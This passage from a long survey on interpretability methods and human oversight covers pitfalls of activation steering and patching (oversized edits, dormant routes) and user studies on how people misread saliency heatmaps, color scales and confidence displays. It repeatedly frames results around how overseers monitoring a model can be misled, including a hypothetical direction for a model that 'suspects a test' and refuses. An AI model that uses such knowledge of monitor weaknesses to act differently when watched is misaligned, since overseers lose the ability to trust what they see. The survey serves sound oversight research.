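Zeroing the output of another head in the last layer of the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. No other component could respond to the edit, so normalization must have caused the rise. An overseer who saw only this result would conclude that the head had been opposing that token.

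Replacing the original output with output from other text keeps the activation more natural, but the result is noisier because it depends on which text the researcher picks. McGrath and colleagues therefore used 15 replacement prompts.

### Edits far larger than natural changes

Steering avoids some problems of ablation because it adds a signal instead of removing one, but the researcher has to choose how much to add. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents its default assistant character and the roles it plays in *Many Are My Names*. To find out what a feature does, they added it at every token with a strength of plus or minus twice its highest recorded activation. They chose such strong edits to make the effects easy to recognize, which helps when labeling features. But a feature never reaches twice its recorded peak in the texts they used, and its activation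 is never negative in any text. The effects therefore show what a feature can do to the model, but not how much it does in an ordinary conversation.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far a successful edit can be from a natural one. They gave a Qwen and a Llama model prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English into Spanish. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, which made the task unclear. They tried to restore the right answer by editing the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompt.

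The researchers made their steering vector by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. At the strength that worked best in earlier tests, the vector was 77 times as long as the median difference between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. The table compares several edits on 64 new prompts per model. The reference edit, which counts as 100%, replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer.

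| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector, shortened to natural size | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector, full size | 54% | 82% |
| Three other meaningful directions, same size | 61% to 67% | −32% to 8% (with random) |
| Random direction, same size | 18% | (in the range above) |

In both models, the full-size vector worked and the natural-size one had almost no effect. The effect in Llama was specific to the vector's direction, but in Qwen, vectors of the same length pointing in other directions worked slightly better, including the steering vector for a different task.

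Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well and tested one task per model, so these ratios may not be typical. The natural edits left earlier tokens unchanged, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples. The failure of these edits therefore doesn't show that the model ignores the task information at that layer. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may also need large vectors because the next layer cancels part of any smaller one. They found that this cancellation weakens once a layer's contribution is more than doubled, but they did not test the explanation on steering.

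Normalization makes an oversized edit even more disruptive. Suppose an activation has length 10. Adding a natural change of length 1 at a right angle turns the activation by about 6 degrees. Adding a vector of length 77 at the same angle turns it by 83 degrees, and after rescaling, everything the model had already computed reaches the next layer at about an eighth of its usual strength. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) found in 18 models that behavior depends on an activation's direction, not its length, so a turn that large could change the output for many reasons.

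Shih and colleagues also describe a small edit that worked. They trained a model to track a puzzle's state by writing it down after every move. One part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the model's internal representation of this bit along only 16 of 3,584 directions and left the written text unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model computed the next bit from the edited value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for edits in 16 random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer changed to match. The edit had therefore altered a value the model went on to use. A changed answer alone would be much weaker evidence of this.

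In one version of the puzzle, an ordinary steering vector produced the right next state 64% of the time. But at most 13% of its squared length lay in those 16 directions, so it probably worked in a different way.

### Patches that open a dormant route

A patch can be small and produce exactly the expected answer, yet work through a route that the model normally doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* demonstrates this with a network that has three hidden units and copies its input. For an input x, the units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so only the third carries x to the output.

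Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5. Patching the first unit alone doesn't change the output, and neither does patching the second, which is zero in both runs. But patching along the diagonal between them changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which makes the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit's value differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers that difference to the second unit, which can affect the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal direction stores the input.

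The paper reports the same effect in GPT-2, using the sentences with two names described earlier. An automated search looked for a direction along which patching would make the model favor the wrong name, first among the neurons in one layer and then in the residual stream. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favor of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

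| What the researchers patched | Neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the neurons, the disconnected part is what the layer's output weights multiply by zero. Removing it eliminated most of the effect, and patching all the neurons at once slightly favored the right name. The search could find an effective direction even after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three patches worked, as one would expect if the model really uses that direction.

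Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information. They also argue that the test rules out good directions. When they removed the disconnected part from the direction of the third unit in the three-unit network, which does carry the signal, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5, keeping only 20% of its effect.

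That 20% depends on normalization. Wu and colleagues left the remaining part of the direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length, but the original paper's patching formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling gives (0, 0.89, 0.45), the patched units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues had expected rescaling to make the test reject the direction even more clearly. The misleading diagonal direction also passes the rescaled test, because only one direction in this network affects the output. The example therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

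Wu and colleagues also object to the size of the effect in GPT-2. The patch among the neurons changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. The original paper had already argued that several components share the signal, so a component is important if patching it removes nearly half the logit difference, even if the answer stays the same. Cutting a typical logit difference of 3.5 by 46.7% still leaves odds of about 6 to 1 for the right name, so few answers should change.

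The whole-layer result is the strongest evidence against the neuron direction. If the model normally used this layer to choose a name, swapping in all of the layer's activations should have had a similar effect. A dormant route does not explain the model's ordinary answers, though an overseer might still care about it because an unusual input could activate it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a screen shows that a direction labeled "suspects a test" is 2 units above its average on a prompt that the model refuses. To test whether the direction contributed to the refusal, a researcher could remove those 2 units, and could also add 2 units on similar prompts where the direction is at its average and the model complies. Both edits stay within the natural range, and each can reveal something that the other misses.

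| Removing it | Adding it | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the output | Changes the output | The model probably uses this direction |
| No change | Changes the output | Another component carries the same information, or the addition opened a dormant route |
| Changes the output | No change | The model needs the direction, but other conditions must also hold |
| No change | No change | The direction may not matter, or later layers cancelled the edits |

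Repeating the edits at several sizes helps with the last case if the researcher reports each size relative to the natural change. Comparing two directions also requires edits of equal size, as in the J-space swaps.

The usual control is to make the same edits along random directions, but it is easy to beat. In GPT-2, the output weights of a block of neurons discard at least three-quarters of the dimensions they receive, so most of a random edit there has no effect. In Shih and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen steering vector would have passed a comparison with a random direction, at 54% to 18%. Only the comparison with other meaningful directions showed that its effect was not specific.

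The researcher also has to choose the output measure before seeing the results. For the refusal, that could be the logit difference between refusing and complying, shown with both probabilities. KL divergence detects any change in the output but doesn't show whether the model became more or less likely to refuse. Peng and colleagues used KL divergence because their model, which passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, was too weak for a more specific measure.

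## Experiments on how people read heatmaps

A person can draw the wrong conclusion from a heatmap by misjudging how large a value is, by relying on a map that does not reflect the model, or by trusting the map or the model too much. Measuring how much scaling contributes requires showing people the same map on different scales and comparing their conclusions. Researchers have done this with clipping limits and, less directly, with color scales. None of these experiments compared individually scaled maps with maps that share a scale, the choice that matters most to an overseer searching many images. Most other studies compared people who had a map with people who had none.

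### Clipping limits and the fit to an object

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, came closest to isolating display scaling. They recruited 90 people (49 online and 41 college students). On each of 60 trials, participants saw a photograph with nine versions of one saliency map and picked every version they thought faithfully captured the object. Thirty participants saw the maps as heatmaps, thirty as contour lines joining points of equal value, and thirty as masks showing only the pixels above a threshold.

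The researchers made all the maps with Grad-CAM and rescaled the values to the range 0 to 1. The nine versions of each map differed only in how they displayed the rescaled values. The researchers varied the threshold for masks, the lowest line drawn for contours, and the lower and upper clipping limits for heatmaps.

The experiment used maps that fit the object badly, so that the answer was not obvious. Some maps overestimated the object, covering at least 75% of it but with at most 25% of the highlighted area on it. Others underestimated it, covering at most 25% of it but with at least 75% of the highlighted area on it. On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map overestimated the object and 2.4 when it underestimated it. For overestimates, the average was 4.2 with contours, 3.9 with heatmaps and 2.6 with masks.

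People therefore tolerated a highlighted background more than a missing part of the object. An overseer may need to do the opposite, because a highlighted background can mean the model relies on the wrong thing.

Participants used the shades of color. The researchers measured how well a map fit the object by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover together. When this measure rose by 0.1, people accepted about 0.8 more versions of a heatmap or contour map, but only 0.4 more versions of a mask. For one photograph of a polar bear, a participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks made from the same saliency map. The first participant seems to have discounted the dimmer areas around the bear, which a mask cannot show as dim.

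The clipping limits affected which versions people accepted. With masks and contours, people preferred a low threshold when the map was too small for the object and a higher one when it was too large. With heatmaps, the lower limit mattered most. The width of the range mattered little if its midpoint stayed the same, so people should respond about the same way to a scale from 0.3 to 0.7 as to one from 0 to 1.

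A designer can therefore make a heatmap seem to fit an object better without changing the model. Suppose a classifier recognizes boats partly by the water, and the map has values of 0.8 on the boat and 0.4 on the water. If the color scale starts at 0.5, the water gets the same color as pixels with a value of zero, and the model appears to use only the boat.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people more often accepted maps with low entropy, meaning that nearly all of a map's values were high or low. The estimated effect was smaller than its margin of error when they analyzed the number of versions each person accepted, but it was clear for masks and contours when they analyzed individual choices. In that analysis, a one-unit rise in entropy cut the odds of acceptance by a factor of about eight for masks and six for contours.

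The thresholding could explain this result even if people don't find crisp maps more convincing. Changing the threshold barely alters a map with only two values, so all nine versions look alike, and someone who accepts one will probably accept the rest. A map with many intermediate values changes shape as the threshold moves, and only some of its versions fit the object.

In the experiment, clipping changed people's judgments of a map. Zhao and colleagues asked only whether the map matched the object, so the experiment does not show that people misjudge how strongly a region affected the model.

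### Rainbow and other color scales

Rainbow scales are common in saliency maps, though designers often warn against them. *Good Colour Maps* (2015) explains that yellow is one of the lightest colors but lies partway along the rainbow scale, so brightness does not rise steadily with the value. Readers may see a feature at yellow or cyan where the data have none, and miss real differences where neighboring colors look alike.

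This is an analysis of color design, and tests with readers have had more mixed results. *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022) compares scales for weather data that contain both very small and very large values. The table shows how often people read the extreme values correctly.

| Color scale | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| New scale designed for large ranges | 71% |
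| Rainbow | 69% |
| ColorCrafter | 33% |
| Viridis | 10% |

Viridis, a popular alternative to the rainbow scale, brightens evenly as the value rises. It probably did badly because many different values had nearly the same shade, whereas a rainbow has more distinct colors to match against a legend. The rainbow was less precise for reading other values. When people answered with a range, their ranges averaged 1.15 wide with the rainbow and 0.36 with the new scale. Hardly anyone made mistakes with any of the scales when comparing two extremes.

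In *Measuring the Effects of Scalar and Spherical Colormaps on Ensembles* (2018), people estimated the average value of groups of colored tubes in images of the brain. A rainbow scale with equally bright colors did not increase the average error, but it made people overshoot more. A consistent overshoot can be worse for an overseer than random error, because it does not average out over more images.

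So the best color scale depends on the task. A rainbow scale can help someone look up a number, but not on a saliency map without a legend, where it still creates false boundaries.

In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tested color scales on saliency maps. They recruited 455 people online and showed each of them 16 images with an AI's prediction and a heatmap. The heatmaps used a blue-white-red scale, a similar scale called Coolwarm, or Cividis, which its designers made for people with color vision deficiency. Participants judged whether the prediction was correct and rated their confidence.

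Participants were right 51.4% of the time, close to chance, but their average confidence was 73%. They gave the same answer in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong, so they could barely tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Labarta and colleagues concluded that the color scale affected people's experience but not their accuracy. However, the tests they report compare participants with and without visual impairments under each scale, not one scale with another. The 78 participants with impairments, most of whom were color-blind, were less confident than the others with all three scales, including Cividis, which was designed for accessibility. On a measure where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every unimpaired participant was more confident than every impaired one, the gap was 0.30 with blue-white-red, 0.46 with Cividis and 0.52 with Coolwarm.

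Nobody in the study judged the predictions without a heatmap, so the overconfidence may have come from the heatmaps, from trust in the AI or from people's general confidence in their own judgment.

### Deciding which part of an image mattered more

An overseer often has to decide which of two things a model relied on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether people can do this with saliency maps. They trained networks to classify pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers that had a word written at the bottom. One network was trained on pictures where the word always named the object, and another on pictures where the word was random.

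To find out what each network relied on, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions. A network that stayed accurate must have been using the picture. The experiment therefore compares people's reading of a heatmap with the effect of an intervention, removing the captions.

Fifty people recruited online each completed six tasks, one for each combination of three classes and two saliency methods. The methods were integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. In each task, participants looked at four images with their saliency maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence.

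People reading the heatmaps correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important to the network 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. For example, when the caption always named the object, the network still recognized cabs mainly from the picture, but people rated the caption as more important. People were about as likely to be highly confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

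The maps seem to have caused much of the error. Whenever one saliency method led people to the right answer, the other did not, although the network and the pictures were the same. Participants who were simply poor at reading heatmaps should have failed with both methods.

Scaling may have made the task harder, though Kim and colleagues did not test this. Suppose a caption covers 500 pixels with a value of 0.8 each, and the picture covers the other 49,676 pixels with a value of 0.02 each. The caption's total is 400 and the picture's is about 994, more than twice as much. On a color scale from 0 to 0.8, however, the caption would be dark red and the picture almost white. A reader would have to add up thousands of nearly invisible values to get the right answer, unless the display printed the two totals.

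The researchers proposed a different method, which scores how sensitive a class is to a concept such as "caption". The scores closely matched the results without captions. But they did not show the scores to participants, so the experiment does not establish that people would read them more accurately than saliency maps.

### Whether having a map helps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images. Of these, 47 compared people who had a map with people who did not. Müller counted 26 studies with a benefit, 33 with no effect and 14 with harm. The counts add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and harm in another. The counts don't show how large the effects were, and only 36 of the 68 studies reported statistical tests.

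The results depended strongly on what people had to do.

| Task | What studies usually found |
|---|---|
| Detect that a model has a bug or relies on a bias | Benefits |
| Learn to tell similar classes apart, with maps as feedback | Benefits |
| Understand why a model confuses two similar classes | No benefit |
| Classify everyday pictures | No convincing benefit |
| Classify medical images, as a specialist | Usually no benefit over working without maps |

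Saliency maps show where in an image a model found its evidence, so they help most when an overseer needs to know that location. For example, a map can reveal that a model recognizes wolves by the snow around them. A map helps less when a model confuses two species of fox, because it highlights the fox for either species.

The first row of the table is encouraging because finding bias is close to what an overseer does, but the benefits were limited. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw saliency maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, but they did not reject it completely. The maps also helped with some defects more than others. When the researchers reset some of a network's weights, much as in the random-weight checks described earlier, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted labels.

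Müller also describes several studies in which maps made people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues asked participants to identify dog breeds in images altered to make the model misclassify them, and found that saliency maps made participants less accurate. Müller suggests that people who did not know the breeds accepted the model's wrong predictions. Cau and colleagues found that maps made people agree more with the model's low-confidence predictions and less with its high-confidence ones. Sayres and colleagues found that maps led doctors to diagnose disease in images of healthy patients.

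These findings are mainly evidence of misplaced trust. Even well-placed maps could make people accept predictions whether or not they were correct. Deliberately distorting the maps had surprisingly little effect on performance. For example, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. People who do equally well with both are probably not using the map's values, so a better color scale would not help them.

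Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that saliency maps helped people slightly in predicting a network's output. The 64 participants, all with a technical background, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in 14 new images. For each image, they studied 12 similar examples and the network's output for each one. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples. Within both the group with maps and the group without, half saw the network's scores for the ten highest-scoring classes.

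Participants who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not. The gain was less than one image in 14 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps did not change participants' confidence, and the class scores had no significant effect on accuracy.

People did worst on the images that the network got wrong, predicting fewer than half of those outcomes correctly. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in only 43% because the researchers had deliberately included many of its errors. They overestimated the network when it failed, which is when an overseer has the most reason to consult a map.

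The maps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 84% of these features were parts of the animal or other things a map can highlight, such as legs or a saddle, compared with 55% without maps. The rest were general properties such as color or image quality, which can also affect a network but have no single location to highlight.

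Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that even someone who notices the right feature cannot tell from a map how far the score would fall without it. The drop could be 0.1 or 0.6. Maps showing the original values might have helped, but the study did not include any.

### How people read colored words

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that people misread displayed values. In the first of its three studies, 50 people each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews, with the words shaded from white to red. They rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random rather than produced by a model, so a poor explanation could not have caused the errors.

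In the second study, 25 participants saw German sentences with random shades. In the third, 60 participants saw shades based on a model's integrated gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues later ran a similar experiment with sentences from Wikipedia (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023). In that experiment, 64 people saw random shades and another 36 saw shades based on a model's values.

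Ratings should depend only on the word's color. Color had by far the largest effect in the first study, so people were reading the display. But other features also changed their ratings, as the table shows for the three original studies and the later one with random shades.

| Feature with a significant effect | English, random | German, random | English, real model | Wikipedia, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
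| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How many sentences the person had already seen | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Rank of the word's color within its sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Word length was the only factor that affected ratings in every study. A longer word has a larger colored area, which probably makes it look more important. In the first study, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell.

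People also let their own opinions affect their ratings. In the first study, where the model's supposed task was to judge whether a review was positive or negative, they gave higher ratings to words that express strong feelings. One participant gave a red period only a 3, saying it was unclear why a period would matter. But punctuation can matter a great deal in a language model, as the section on attention showed, so this participant discounted the color because of an assumption that may be false.

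The effect of a word's color rank is most relevant to shared scales. In the first study, a shade meant the same value in every sentence, but people still gave a word a lower rating when other words in the sentence were darker. One participant gave a light pink "Best" a 2 because other words were a deeper red. If people mainly compare colors within a sentence, a shared scale may not be enough for them to notice that one sentence has much smaller values than another. The evidence is mixed, since rank had a significant effect in only two of the four experiments.

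Some participants also treated a very light color as no color. One wrote that the model "probably didn't even notice" a lightly shaded word. A small nonzero value can therefore look like zero even when the software displays it correctly.

The colors of neighboring words also affected how important people thought a word was. In the experiment with random shades, Jacovi and colleagues found that people's rating of a word moved toward the color of the word on its left if the two formed a common phrase. For example, if "York" had a medium shade, a darker "New" would raise its rating. A dark but unrelated neighbor made the word seem less important. When the shades showed a model's values, the word on the right influenced ratings within phrases instead, so it is uncertain which neighbor has the effect.

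The experiment with a model's values used SHAP, a method that splits a prediction among the parts of the input. The researchers divided every SHAP value by 0.405, the largest in their data, so all the sentences shared one scale. They did not include a version that scaled each sentence to its own maximum, so the experiment did not directly test the effect of a shared scale.

### Bar charts and corrected colors

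In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two ways of reducing these distortions. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colors, 50 with a bar chart and 50 with corrected colors.

The bar chart removed the effect of word length by giving every word the same drawing area. Its ends were fixed at 0 and 1, which the researchers had expected to stop people from judging words relative to one another. But a word's rank still affected how people judged it, so showing a fixed reference point was not enough to make people use it.

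To correct the colors, the researchers used the ratings from the first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate. Software then made those words lighter or darker to compensate. With the corrected colors, people's ratings no longer drifted as they saw more sentences. This is only weak evidence that the correction worked, because the drift was not significant with ordinary colors in that study either. The correction also replaced the distortion from word length with a different distortion that was just as strong.

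Correcting colors can also give two words with the same value different shades, so readers would have to know the correction to recover the value from the color. A bar chart avoids this problem and is easier to check, so it seems the better choice for short texts.

### Data scientists and clinicians

Most participants in these experiments were not specialists, but the evidence on data scientists suggests that training may not help much. Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools in 2020, and later reviews describe a general tendency to trust them too much. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) states that data scientists tend to misuse tools like SHAP and rely on them too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists trusted the tools' explanations too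 much, especially those of widely used tools. It adds that people who have spent a long time building a model are more inclined to accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

This is evidence of misplaced trust, but it doesn't show that data scientists misread a chart's scale. Someone can read every value on a SHAP chart correctly and still wrongly assume that the values describe the model accurately.

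Clinicians have found faults in the maps themselves that a new color scale would not fix. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) built a system that detects a group of rare muscle diseases in scans and produces saliency maps. Seven radiologists marked the diseased areas on the same scans, commented on the maps, and rated their satisfaction and trust. The study found that the maps were not specific enough about anatomy and fell short of what clinicians need.

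The display can still matter to specialists. Only two studies in Müller's review changed how the maps looked while keeping the saliency method the same. In one, people did equally well whether a heatmap or blurring marked the important areas. In the other, Famiglini and colleagues asked radiologists to diagnose bone fractures. The more experienced radiologists did better with finely detailed maps than with coarse ones. Less experienced radiologists did better with an ordinary heatmap than with one that used red or blue to indicate whether there was a fracture. The same display may therefore not suit both groups, and testing it with one group cannot establish that the other will read it correctly.

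## Experiments on how people read confidence figures and model internals

A percentage looks easier to read than a heatmap because the reader already knows its scale. People trust an AI more when it displays high confidence, but seeing the figure often doesn't improve their decisions. Researchers have run fewer tests of displays of a model's internal state, and in the largest one described here, it is hard to tell whether people learned about the model or only about the display.

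### Showing how confident the AI is

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. After each of 40 predictions, participants chose whether to keep their own answer or use the AI's. Half of them also saw how often the AI was correct on similar people, for example "8 times out of 10". The AI's probabilities were well calibrated, so these figures were accurate apart from rounding.

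Without the message, people chose the AI's answer about equally often regardless of its confidence. With the message, they chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. This held even for participants who had to decide without seeing its prediction.

The final answers were no more accurate, however. The AI was right in 75% of these cases and people on their own in 65%. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. Even when the AI was unsure, their own judgment was less accurate than the AI's, as it was at every other confidence level. When the AI was confident, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing confidence could help more when people know things the AI doesn't.

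In a second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction, instead of a confidence figure. The researchers had hoped that people would trust the AI less when no bar stood out. The chart had no visible effect on when people trusted the AI, though nine people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

The message also rounded confidence to the nearest tenth, so anything above 95% appeared as "10 times out of 10". A calibrated model is wrong on one in 25 of the predictions it makes with 96% confidence, but "10 times out of 10" means it is never wrong. The experiment did not test whether this rounding affected people's trust.

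*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) notes that later results have been mixed. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the AI when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. But in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which tested a tool for breast cancer care, low displayed confidence made people slower and slightly less accurate. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to overreliance on the AI, but people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, so they may instead have rejected correct suggestions.

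Displayed confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In a randomized experiment, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgment moved toward the AI's displayed confidence and stayed there after they stopped using the AI. For most users, this made their self-confidence less accurate. An overseer who spends weeks with a monitor whose displayed confidence is too high might remain overconfident when working without it.

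### When an exaggerated figure helps

Accurate confidence figures do not always lead to the best decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people would respond to an AI's advice, then adjusted the displayed confidence to improve people's final predictions. Across four tasks with hundreds of participants, showing the AI as more confident than it was improved those predictions, even when the original figures were well calibrated.

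This effect could occur if people give advice too little weight. Suppose a person thinks an event has a 40% chance, a well-calibrated AI says 80%, and the person has no information that the AI lacks. Averaging the two gives 60%. If the screen shows 100% instead, averaging gives 70%, which is closer to 80%.

This adjustment works only while people discount the figure. A reader who takes a displayed 100% literally ends up further from the truth than one who sees the calibrated 80%. The adjusted figure would also be wrong for any software that uses it to decide when to raise an alarm. Vodrahalli and colleagues measured performance by people's confidence in their final predictions as well as by accuracy, so their result doesn't mean that people gave more correct answers in every task. A designer who adjusts the figure could keep the calibrated value available beside it.

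### Confidence in words

Chatbot users usually see no confidence figure and have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants read a language model's answers to 40 questions, most with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Participants never saw the probability the model assigned to each answer.

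The table shows how well each set of estimates separated right answers from wrong ones when the models explained their answers in their usual style. The measure is AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model and type of question | Model's own probability | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

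The models' probabilities thus contained useful information that their explanations did not convey. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the models began their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and the researchers varied the length of the explanation. People responded strongly to the wording. They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Longer words had a similar effect in the heatmap experiments.

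The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's probability, by keeping only the trials where the two matched. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. People chose the model's answer in 82% of all multiple-choice responses. No participant used a system whose wording always matched, so the experiment can't show how people would adapt to one.

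Matching an answer's wording to its probability is a form of display scaling, because two cutoffs reduce a continuous probability to three phrases. With cutoffs at 0.4 and 0.8, for example, answers with probabilities of 0.41 and 0.79 would both begin with "I am somewhat sure".

People also assign substantially different numbers to the same expression of probability, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) points out. The paper compares language models with a benchmark that combines 20 studies of people, and finds that "possible" varies most across the models. An overseer and a model could therefore use the same word for very different risks.

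Percentages avoid this ambiguity, but researchers have not settled which format works best. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, category labels and sentences, and describes the effect of a confidence indicator's style on people's views of a chatbot as still unclear. The effect of decimals is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues showed whole numbers out of ten and Steyvers and colleagues showed no numbers, so neither experiment tested whether 87.31% persuades people more than 87%.

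*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) varied whether people saw a language model's uncertainty about a whole response or about parts of it. When the display gave the uncertainty of individual relations stated in the response, people did fewer internet searches, checked fewer of the links provided, and relied more on the model and its uncertainty figures. An overseer could likewise make fewer independent checks just because a display looks thorough.

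### Highlighting improbable code

Another approach is to show people which parts of an output the model was least sure of. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested this with 30 programmers at a large technology company. Each programmer corrected three faulty programs written by an AI, with up to ten minutes for each. One program had no highlights, another had highlights on tokens the AI had given a low probability, and the third had highlights on tokens other programmers had tended to change.

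| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests the corrected program passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of the highlights, from 1 to 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than highlighting nothing. Programmers worked significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. They were also faster with the edit-based highlights than with none, but that difference was only marginally significant. The differences in tests passed could have been due to chance.

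A low token probability often means that several choices would work. When a model names a new variable, many names are suitable, so each gets a small share of the total probability. In one task, the main error was an extra "0" in the program's output, but the probability-based highlights instead marked correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". The percentages accurately described what the model might write next, but the programmers needed to know which parts of the code were wrong.

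The researchers made the edit-based highlights by asking six programmers to fix each of these same programs and highlighting whatever at least four of them changed. This came close to giving participants an answer key, an advantage that a tool for new programs would lack because it would have to predict the edits.

The probability-based highlights also had only two levels. The researchers highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a threshold they chose so that both methods marked about the same amount of text. A token with a probability of 69% therefore looked the same as one with 1%. Graded shading would have distinguished them, but it would not have moved the highlights from correct words to errors. In interviews, programmers strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities, which they thought could be distracting. The study did not test whether shading made them work better.

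### A display of personality traits

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) tested a display of model internals on ordinary users. Their chat interface, built at MIT, showed how strongly the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was expressing six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness.

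To find the vector for a trait, the researchers had the model answer questions while following instructions to express the trait, and again while following instructions to express its opposite. They averaged the activations in each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. The raw score for a new message is

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here v is the trait vector and a is the activation at the last token of the user's message, after layer 11. The product a · v is a weighted sum like the one in a linear probe, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The score measures how far the activation extends along the trait vector, in multiples of that vector's length. It can be computed before the model starts its reply.

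Raw scores cannot be compared across traits. A 0.5 for empathy might be a stronger expression than a 0.5 for toxicity, and the researchers worried that users would treat the two as equal. So they simulated conversations designed to push each trait to its extremes and recorded the highest score, s_max, and the lowest, s_min. The display divides positive scores by s_max and negative scores by s_min, caps the result at 1, and shows negative scores under the name of the opposite trait.

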